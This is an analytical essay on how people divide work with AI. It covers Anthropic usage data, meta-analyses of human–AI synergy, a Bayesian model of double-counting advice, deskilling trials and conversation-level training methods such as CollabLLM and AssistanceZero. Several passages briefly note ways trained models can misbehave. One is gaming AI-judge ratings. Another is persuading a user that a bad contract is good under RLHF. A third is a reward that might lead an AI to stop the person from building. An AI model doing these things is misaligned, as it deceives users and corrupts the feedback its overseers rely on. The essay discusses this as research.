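Better models are surely part of the explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions by people fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily through the autumn, without a jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that people were also gaining trust and attempting more ambitious work, and that models could already handle more independence than users gave them.

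Product design also affects how much people delegate, since they delegate more in Claude Code than in chat even with the same model. Anthropic's switch to automated checks in August 2026 will complicate later comparisons, because the share of sessions without manual approval would be much higher than 40% even if users' trust had not changed.

The tasks changed at the same time. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Fixing a bug often takes several rounds and a data summary may take only one, so this shift could be mistaken for growing trust.

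In the survey that Anthropic linked to usage data, users who delegated more to Claude (those with a higher automation share) expected greater benefits from AI for their pay, job security and sense of meaning. They were also more likely to think that AI was making their skills more valuable, and as likely as other users to say that they were learning more. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more, although the pattern held after Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude. Anthropic also notes that these are self-assessments, so people's skills could still be eroding.

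When asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half of the respondents wanted to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts, so some must have wanted both. Neither a model that always consults the user nor one that never does would suit them.

Training is the explanation these records test least. None of the studies gave similar users two versions of a model that differed only in the rewards used to train them. If Claude had learned to ask fewer questions, its users would have sent fewer replies, and their conversations would have looked more automated whether or not they wanted to delegate. The records would look the same if users had asked for fewer interruptions and Anthropic had changed Claude in response.

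Outsiders can't easily determine how people divide work with AI, because the companies that hold the conversation data also sell the models. These companies benefit from evidence that agents work for hours without help, which attracts buyers, and also from evidence that AI assists people, which reassures the public and lawmakers. Anthropic has published both kinds, along with some findings that serve neither purpose. But it chooses the categories and uses Claude to apply them, and no one outside the company can check how individual conversations were classified.

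## When human involvement improves the result

Usage records show how much people delegate to AI, but not whether they should delegate less. If a person's involvement wouldn't improve the work, a model that finishes alone saves that person time. A push toward automation does harm only where human judgment would have improved the result, or where the person would have learned from doing the work.

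### Better than the person, or better than both

In the earlier contract example, the factory owner scored 55 out of 100 alone and the AI scored 80 alone. If the two together scored 72 instead of 90, the AI would have improved her result by 17 points, but her involvement would have made the contract 8 points worse than the AI's own. A study that never tested the AI alone would show only the improvement.

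If the law or the harm from rare mistakes rules out letting the AI work alone, the person and the AI together only need to do better than the person would alone. If either could do the job alone, the combination needs to outperform the better of the two, which researchers call synergy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations did worse than the better of people alone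 and AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it did better by 0.19. The gain for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work often includes routine parts that an AI can fill in around a person's ideas. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

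The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review shows this clearly, because the AI was 73% accurate on both of these tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
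| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI.

The average loss may apply more to one way of working together than to people and AI in general. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but this is very weak evidence because they produced only four results. The review also left out tasks that neither could do alone, where working together would help most.

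The baseline is also slightly unfair to the combinations. The researchers used the results to decide whether people or AI did better alone, so when the two were about equally good, one sometimes scored higher only by chance. An organization choosing in advance would not always pick the better one.

### Newer systems, similar results

Most of the AI in that review was older than today's chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, a sign that the loss might be shrinking.

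A newer synthesis suggests that the loss persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and found 1,955 results in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

The second comparison uses only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten of all results included a score for the AI alone. There is therefore far more evidence on whether AI helps people than on whether people help AI. The first comparison may also overstate how much AI helps, since smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits.

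Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. This supports the idea that people and AI should do different parts of a job instead of both doing all of it. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 more. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which is a more serious limit because most of the models in them are probably well behind current ones.

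Medicine has some of the most carefully tested examples. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of doctors using AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. That is a large benefit from AI, but the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone.

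A trial of diagnosis from written cases tested GPT-4 both alone and as an aid to doctors. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who can see the AI's answer, and also knows things the AI doesn't, can still do worse than the AI. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) explain how in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

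Suppose that before agreeing to a penalty, the owner wants to estimate how late her shipments will run. She looks at last year's shipping records. The AI uses many of the same records, plus port data she has never seen. When its estimate is close to hers, she takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident. But much of the agreement comes from records they both used, so she has counted the same evidence twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

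In the model, the person and the AI each average a number of clues about an unknown quantity. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, so a higher number is better. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H the precision of the owner's clues and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that she already has. The average squared errors are then

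- owner alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- owner with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

With no overlap, the final term is zero and working together always beats working alone. The term grows with the overlap, because the AI gives her less new information and she double-counts more of what she already knew.

If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the formulas give these ranges for the AI's precision:

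| Overlap | Owner alone is best | Together is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | below 3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 60% | below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| 80% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

At 60% overlap, a weak AI makes the owner's estimates worse, because it adds little new information and a lot of false confirmation. A somewhat better AI helps her. But once its precision passes 1.2, the AI does better without her. She still has information the AI lacks, but her double-counting now does more harm than that information does good.

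If she combined the two estimates correctly, this threshold would not exist, because her extra information could only help. The case for automation in the model therefore comes entirely from how people use the AI's advice. But the model doesn't include the owner's time, so in practice a company might reasonably leave her out even if she would improve the estimate slightly.

A second opinion can be very valuable when its errors overlap little with those of the first. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. Their agreement could make them confident enough to start treatment, even if neither would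 be alone.

A better score when the AI is tested alone may therefore do little for the person using it. If the AI got better at reading the shipping records that the owner already understands, it is more accurate, but she learns little from it that is new.

Under the model, several changes could raise the threshold. Training could teach people to ask what an AI's answer is based on. An interface could separate new information from old, for example by telling the owner what the port data alone implies. Developers could also train AI to predict what people miss. In the table, cutting the overlap from 60% to 20% raises the threshold from 1.2 to 3.1, so the AI would have to be about three times as precise as the owner before it did better without her.

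Teaching people may be the least reliable of these. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy. That training did not focus on double-counting, so a course that does might work better.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This assumes that the AI can keep acquiring relevant information. The owner may be negotiating a loan that she has told nobody about and that affects how large a penalty the factory could survive. If the AI runs out of accessible information before it reaches the threshold, her involvement remains worthwhile.

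The model also describes only one of the mistakes people make, counting advice twice. The doctors with GPT-4 scored almost the same as those without it, which looks more like the result of ignoring good advice.

One way to avoid both mistakes is to have a formula combine the answers, so that no doctor has to decide how far to trust the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Pooling diagnoses from both this way gave more accurate results than either doctors or AI alone, because the two tended to make different errors. This is good evidence that human judgment can add information to an AI's answer, even where doctors who consult an AI fail to benefit.

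### Faster together, but mostly the agent

Agents make the question harder to answer, because a person can be present for a whole task without contributing to it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied people reproducing published research, which means rerunning a paper's code to check whether it gives the reported result. The best agents now score close to 100% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of work, and the study examined whether such agents help people with papers from outside the benchmark.

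Five of the researchers took part. They made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, half by hand and half with an agent running GPT-5.4. The agent could work without approval but had instructions to consult the person if it was still stuck after two or three tries. Each attempt had a three-hour limit.

Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true gap is probably larger, since five of the 25 manual attempts ran out of time and none of the joint ones did. In 19 of the 25 joint attempts, however, the agent did all the work after the person started it.

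This is a clear success for people working with AI by the first of the two comparisons, but the speedup in those 19 attempts came from automation. The study had no group in which the agent worked without a person available, so it can't show whether people improved the results. It also didn't check whether the results were correct, because nobody had established the right answers for these papers.

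The other six attempts show what a person can still contribute. In one, the agent made a major error and the person had to redirect it. In another, it needed the person to clarify the task's scope before it could begin. In a third, it spent a long time on the wrong approach, then stopped as instructed and suggested a different one, which worked once the person agreed.

If an agent needs a person's help in about a quarter of attempts, and nobody knows in advance which ones, either someone can watch every attempt or the agent can call someone when it needs help. Calling for help is far more efficient, since watching every attempt wastes most of the person's time, but it depends on training the agent to recognize when it is stuck and say so. Human attention may also be more useful at some stages than at others. For instance, Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission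 requests.

Nadgir and colleagues also acknowledge that their timings don't account for the understanding of a study's code and data that someone gains by reproducing it by hand. For a researcher who plans to build on that study, this understanding may be worth the extra hours.

### What people can do afterward

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this kind of loss in a randomized trial. They recruited 52 software developers, mostly junior, to learn Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Everyone got the same two programming tasks and a short explanation of the concepts. Half also had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Afterward, everyone took a quiz without AI.

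According to Anthropic, which ran the study, developers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant:

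| Way of using the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

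The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and they finished slightly sooner. Those who relied on it to fix errors took the longest and learned the least, even though they were heavily involved throughout. Time spent working with an AI is therefore a poor guide to whether it improves someone's abilities.

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The overall difference between 50% and 67% is stronger evidence, because access to the AI was assigned at random. But the quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later.

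Studies of doctors can test the effects of AI over a longer period by measuring how well they work when they go back to working without it. One worrying result comes from Poland, where doctors used AI that can highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. Sánchez reports that after AI became routine, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study only compared results before and after, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the drop.

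A newer Norwegian trial did not find this effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
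|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, after allowing for differences between patients. The AI seems to have helped without teaching the doctors much or weakening their skills.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out a small loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, and most of the doctors had used the AI in only about a hundred. But a relative drop as large as the Polish one falls just outside the trial's margin of error for both groups. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

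The colonoscopy AI also left the doctors with most of the work. They still guided the instrument, examined the bowel and decided what to remove. Developers who ask an AI to write all their code get much less practice, which may be why the programming trial found a loss and the Norwegian one didn't.

In a survey that Anthropic linked to its usage data, 68% of respondents said they were learning more with AI, with little difference between people who delegated heavily to AI and those who delegated lightly. These self-assessments can't rule out that skills are eroding.

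Also, the survey compares heavier and lighter delegators, all of whom use Claude, whereas the programming trial compared people with and without AI. If everyone who used AI learned somewhat less, the survey would still show no difference between its two groups. Both findings could also be true of the same person. A developer who delegates a lot may take on more varied projects and learn something from each, without learning to find the errors in her own code. She might not notice the gap until she had to work without the AI.

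A loss of skill would also change the answer for later tasks. In the model of double-counting, suppose the owner's overlap with the AI is 20% and her information becomes half as precise because she has stopped practicing. The point at which the AI does better without her falls from 3.1 to 1.5 if the overlap stays the same, and falls less if the overlap shrinks too. A test on a single contract might then correctly find that she should leave the job to the AI, even though she had so little to add because she had left the job to the AI for years.

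## Training rewards that cover the whole conversation

If people improve a result mainly by knowing things the AI doesn't, a model should learn to get that knowledge from them. A model learns this poorly when its rewards are based on replies that no one has responded to yet. The smallest change would be to keep the training algorithms but score each reply by how the conversation turns out.

### The objective

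Suppose a user sends a request and also knows some relevant facts, z, that she hasn't mentioned. For the factory owner, z includes how large a late-delivery penalty her business could survive. The model never sees z, but her replies depend on it. If τ is the whole conversation, training looks for the model that maximizes

average of [R(τ, z) − w × C(τ)]

R scores how well the conversation met her needs, C is the effort she spent reading and replying, and w sets how much that effort lowers the overall reward. The average covers many requests and the many ways each conversation could go.

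*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best result the model can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast, the model could ask what they are eating or what wood the table is made of. The question about the wood is probably worth more if the picture is for a furniture catalog. As in the contract example, a question is worth asking if its value exceeds the burden of answering it.

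### Looking one question ahead

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version that allowed at most one question. They used short factual queries with several possible answers and created a simulated user for each answer. A query about football, for example, might come from one user meaning soccer and another meaning American football. If the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the model then answered. If it answered immediately, it could satisfy only the users whose meaning it had guessed. The team preferred whichever response satisfied more users, broke ties in favor of answering directly, and trained models on these preferences with DPO.

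Models trained on the labels asked better questions. A version of Meta's Llama 3 that always asked a question scored 36.5 out of 100 for answer accuracy when trained on the labels, compared with 30.9 when trained on an ordinary reward model's preferences. A version that could choose whether to ask scored 29.1, and one that always answered directly scored 24.8.

Choosing when to ask a clarifying question was harder. A similar model based on Llama 2 distinguished ambiguous queries from clear ones 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from asking at random. The accuracy measure also did not account for the user's time, so the model that always asked scored highest.

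### CollabLLM, from reply to update

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. To score one candidate reply, their method works like this:

1. A second model plays the user. It has a goal, such as a particular finished article, that the model in training can't see.
2. The two models continue the conversation from the candidate reply for a limited number of turns. They can do this several times, because the conversation could go in different directions.
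3. The software extracts the finished work from each continuation and compares it with a reference solution.
4. It subtracts a penalty for length, adds an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and averages the results.

The reward for the reply is therefore

average over simulated futures of [task score − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's rating]

where λ sets the price of length. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the simplest variant, the model learns to imitate the best replies. Other variants use DPO or PPO.

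A request for a function that splits a text file into words shows why later turns matter. One possible reply gives complete code that also removes punctuation and common words without asking the user. Another asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge rated the first reply more helpful. A check of the code gave both replies zero, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second had none. When Wu and colleagues simulated two or three further turns, the second reply scored much higher, because the answers to its questions led to working code.

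They trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it with a simulated user. The middle column below shows the same model without this training but instructed to ask questions. The last column shows the variant trained with DPO on fresh conversations.

| Task | Original model | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the reference) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
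| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The average improvement over the instructed model was 18.5%, but that is only about two to four points because the scores were low. An AI judge's rating of interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents. Since the reward included a similar rating, the model may partly have learned to produce what AI judges rate highly.

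The study with real users is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It was also 15.6% faster than the model that had only been told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. One participant liked CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of," while another complained that it asked for information they had already given. But everyone had to exchange at least eight turns with their assistant, so the study can't show whether some would have preferred a finished draft right away.

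CollabLLM also learned to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it asked needlessly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If a needless question is as bad as a missed one, the trained model makes fewer mistakes than the original only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous.

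The judge's rating may be part of the cause, since it can add as much to the reward as the task score. Suppose two replies lead to equally good contracts of the same length, but the judge rates the conversation 0.9 when the model asks a question and 0.4 when it doesn't. Training would favor asking even though the question didn't improve the contract.

### Which turn deserves the credit

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which turns contributed to it. If the model asks the factory owner a shrewd question about late deliveries and then a pointless one about fonts, a high score for the finished contract rewards both questions.

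Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, divide the score among the turns. They train a second model to give every turn a score, s, so that the scores together predict how well the conversation ended. In the more stable version of the method, turn k then receives this share of the final reward:

exp(s_k / η) / [sum of exp(s_j / η) over all turns j]

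A small η gives nearly all the reward to the highest-scoring turn, and a large η divides it almost equally. For example, if η is 1 and the question about late deliveries scores 2, the draft 1 and the question about fonts 0, they receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with simulated students, writers and patients. With the GRPO algorithm, they got these results:

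| Task | Before training | One score for all turns | Score divided by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math tutoring (correct answers) | 25.8% | 26.4% | 31.1% |
| Document writing (similarity to the reference) | 25.0 | 39.3 | 42.8 |
| Medical recommendation (diagnosis score) | 25.5 | 66.4 | 71.7 |

In writing and medicine, most of the gain came from rewarding the conversation's outcome at all, while in tutoring nearly all of it came from dividing that reward among the turns. Dividing it at random was no better overall than giving every turn the same score, so it matters which turns get the credit.

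The learned scores also roughly matched human opinion. Three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the method matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58, but using such a large model as a judge throughout training would be slow and expensive.

### Anticipating the user's reply

Good collaborators can often anticipate each other's objections. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested whether CollabLLM's training indirectly teaches a model to do this. They trained Qwen3.5-2B with CollabLLM's method, then had it answer a question and write the user's next message. An AI judge decided whether that message was a real response to the answer.

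Training on example conversations raised the share of real responses from 1% to 48% on one set of tasks and from 2% to 46% on another. But accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.9% to 40.3%, probably because the model had overfitted to about 5,000 examples. Reinforcement learning raised the shares to only 10% and 9%, but it also raised accuracy to 67.4%. Learning to work with people therefore needn't make a model worse at solving problems alone, though this was a preliminary test of one small model. The test also measured whether the model could write a plausible user message, which isn't the same as helping a user.

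In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train the skill directly. At each turn, their model can ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft it showed. Before showing a draft, it predicts the user's reply and, if it expects the user to be dissatisfied, revises the draft up to three times. During training, a simulated user also replies to the drafts the model discarded, so the model can learn from every prediction.

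The factory owner would benefit if the model detected that it had left out a delivery address she mentioned earlier. But it can't predict how large a penalty she could survive. Zeng and colleagues recognize this limit and write that the model should request information that only the user has.

They compared the method with ordinary GRPO, which used the same reward for the whole conversation. Accuracy in mathematics was 79.6% with the new method and 74.1% with GRPO. The advantage in programming was 2.1 points, less than the margin of error. In conversations where users replied at all, adding the prediction training to an otherwise identical model reduced the number of replies they had to write by 8% in programming and 17% in writing.

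No real people took part, and the simulated user came from the same family of models as the assistant. Real people may be harder to predict, since even leading models did poorly at predicting how the professionals in the KOLAB recordings would respond to AI output.

### Practicing with easy users

All these methods depend on simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how realistic such users are. They gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer service tasks with the same AI agent.

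The simulators were too easy to deal with. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for the GPT-4o simulator, and 29.0% of their messages were short, compared with 1.0%. Simulators also tended to give all their details at the start and were less likely to complain when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with a simulator.

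Suh, Raj and colleagues (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026) tested whether training with unrealistic simulated users affects the resulting assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant identically except for the user simulator, then had 283 people compare the assistants while writing. The copy trained with an ordinary model playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no detectable improvement. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real people's messages to chatbots won 58.1%.

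In a separate automatic test, using a larger model to role-play the user didn't help significantly, but using a larger one trained on real messages did help. Greater ability seems to make a role-playing model more fluent without making it more like a person.

CollabLLM is a partial counterexample, because it was also trained with a role-playing model and real users still preferred it. The two studies used different assistants and rewards, so it isn't clear what made the difference. Suh and colleagues relied entirely on AI judges, whereas CollabLLM's training compared the finished work with a reference. That comparison may explain the different results, by giving CollabLLM less opportunity to exploit its simulated partner.

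Training simulators on real messages doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. One trained on real chatbot conversations scored 62.0, the best role-playing model scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Specialized simulators probably did badly because they struggled to follow the complicated customer service instructions. A simulator may therefore need to learn from people doing the kind of work the assistant will help with.

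Making simulated users less patient may also help. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an image-generation assistant with simulated users who answered only what it asked, some of whom stopped answering after a while. They hid some of the details in a description of an image and rewarded the assistant for recovering them. In 456 sessions with 76 real people, who could stop at any time, the trained assistant helped them match a reference image more closely. It also asked fewer questions and took less time, so practice with simulated users can teach a model to ask better questions without asking more.

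### When the price of a question is too high

A charge for the user's effort discourages needless questions, but it can also teach a model to do everything at once. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, show this with the reward

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

Suppose someone asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without saying whether they mean the men's or women's team. The model can ask which team, give both answers, or guess. If asking would raise its expected accuracy by 30 points, it should ask when α is 20 but not when α is 40. If α and β are both high, it should guess.

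Berant and colleagues gave the model these penalties as part of its input and trained it to adapt to them. It could also handle penalties that were not used in training, which models given only written instructions failed to do. A developer could therefore set a high penalty for asking questions about a blog post and a low one for asking about a contract. But an employer who wants uninterrupted work may set the penalty higher than the person using the AI would.

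Even a tiny effort penalty can have a large effect under GRPO. In Zeng and colleagues' reward, the penalty is at most 0.01, while a perfect result receives 1. Suppose eight attempts at the owner's contract get the same task score. In seven, the model writes the contract immediately, with equal effort. In the eighth, it first explains two exit clauses and lets her choose, so the reward is lower only because of the extra effort. GRPO divides that difference by the spread of rewards in the group, which gives the attempt in which the model consulted her an advantage of −2.47, almost regardless of how small the penalty is.

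That result is right if she doesn't care which exit clause she gets. If she does care but the task score doesn't account for her preference, training will still discourage the model from offering her the choice.

Zeng and colleagues' results show that a model may consult people very little even when its reward covers the whole conversation. The model trained with ordinary GRPO finished every writing task in a single turn, without using any feedback. The untrained model had done the same, so training did not cause this behavior, but it did not correct it either. With the new method, questions made up 32.7% of the model's actions in writing, 2.9% in programming and none in mathematics.

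Asking almost no questions in programming and mathematics may have been reasonable, since the mathematics problems were complete and the programming requests left few details open. When the team changed the training to keep questions common, task scores fell in all three areas. The model could also show the user a draft and get their reaction, which can work as well as asking a question if the draft is easy to change.

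### A better conversation about a finished task

These methods address the first two claims about why AI development might favor replacing human judgment. The reward no longer penalizes a question just because nobody has answered it yet, and the training tasks now include users who have information the model needs. The owner will probably get a contract that suits her better, with less effort.

Rewards that cover the whole conversation usually still score the finished task. Wu and colleagues criticize AI research for focusing on work that models complete alone, yet their task score compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. In Wang and colleagues' tutoring test, a simulated student reveals a problem bit by bit, and the model succeeds if the final answer is correct. The test doesn't measure whether a student could solve the next problem. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge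 that their method "mainly serves task completion."

Better conversation can therefore still serve automation. A model can learn to ask the owner for the few facts it lacks and then make every other decision itself, treating her mostly as a source of information.

An automatic task score can also differ from the user's opinion of the result. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check in Zhou and colleagues' customer service study, people judged 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

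Rewarding satisfaction instead might teach a model to ask questions that reassure people without helping them, which would lead them to check its work less. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered an AI's clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check its work. But they rated the usefulness of its responses at 5.6 on average, compared with 5.4 for responses given without questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

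The objective doesn't require either score, since R could measure anything about the conversation that matters to the user. In most of these experiments, though, the goal is fixed before the first message. When CollabLLM helps with an article, the score compares the result with an article somebody has already written, so a suggestion that leads to a different and better article can lower the score. If a conversation about late deliveries made the factory owner realize she should turn this customer down, a model scored against a reference contract would get no credit for that.

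## Training objectives that measure what the person can do

CollabLLM and similar methods mostly score a finished document or program against a fixed reference. Other objectives base the reward on the person, and they differ in what developers would have to measure about that person.

| Objective | What earns a reward | What developers need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Achieving a goal that only she knows | Her goal, and how she acts on it |
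| Empowerment | Giving her actions more influence over what happens later | How later events depend on her actions |
| Team performance | Good decisions by her and the AI together, minus her effort | When she is right, and when she follows advice |
| Later unaided performance | Helping her do better once the AI is gone | Her results on a later test |

### Pursuing a goal only the person knows

An assistance game has two players, a person and an AI, who share one reward. The reward depends on the person's goal, which the AI can't see. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to two earlier papers. In one of them, from 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

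Write θ for the goal, s for the current situation, h for the person's action and a for the AI's action. Training looks for the AI that maximizes

average of the sum over all steps t of γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The person acts knowing θ. The AI sees only the situations and actions so far, so it has to infer θ from what she does.

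An assistance game resembles the objective for whole conversations, with θ in place of the facts the user hadn't mentioned, but the person also works toward the goal, so the AI can learn by watching her and take over part of the job. Under RLHF, a model can score well by persuading the factory owner that a bad contract is good. In an assistance game, persuading her gains the model nothing, because the reward depends on her goal and not on her approval.

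Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. A person and an AI build a house together, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints.

PPO failed at this. Early in training, most of the AI's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the AI only for the blocks it placed helped a little, but the team warns that this could be dangerous because it might give the AI a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

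Their own method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block the person wants in each position and what she will do next. A separate search procedure uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. The table shows the results with a simulated player.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
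| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that the AI broke the remaining misplaced blocks after they had broken one or two.

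Minecraft suits the method because the goal is set by a blueprint before anyone starts. The method also needs a realistic simulated person, which Laidlaw and colleagues built from 18 recorded sessions with five players. For language models, they suggest having one model play a user with a given task while another judges whether the task was completed. This is close to how CollabLLM already works, and it would have the same problem of simulated users who are unrealistically easy to work with.

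Real users often don't have a blueprint. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) traced where the requirements came from in 638 real chatbot conversations. Users did 75% to 89% of the work of shaping goals, but the AI's share was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims. Users also kept adding requirements in response to what the AI did, most often after it showed them a draft or other output. If the owner works out her limit on late-delivery penalties only after reading a draft, θ was incomplete when the conversation began, and the draft helped complete it.

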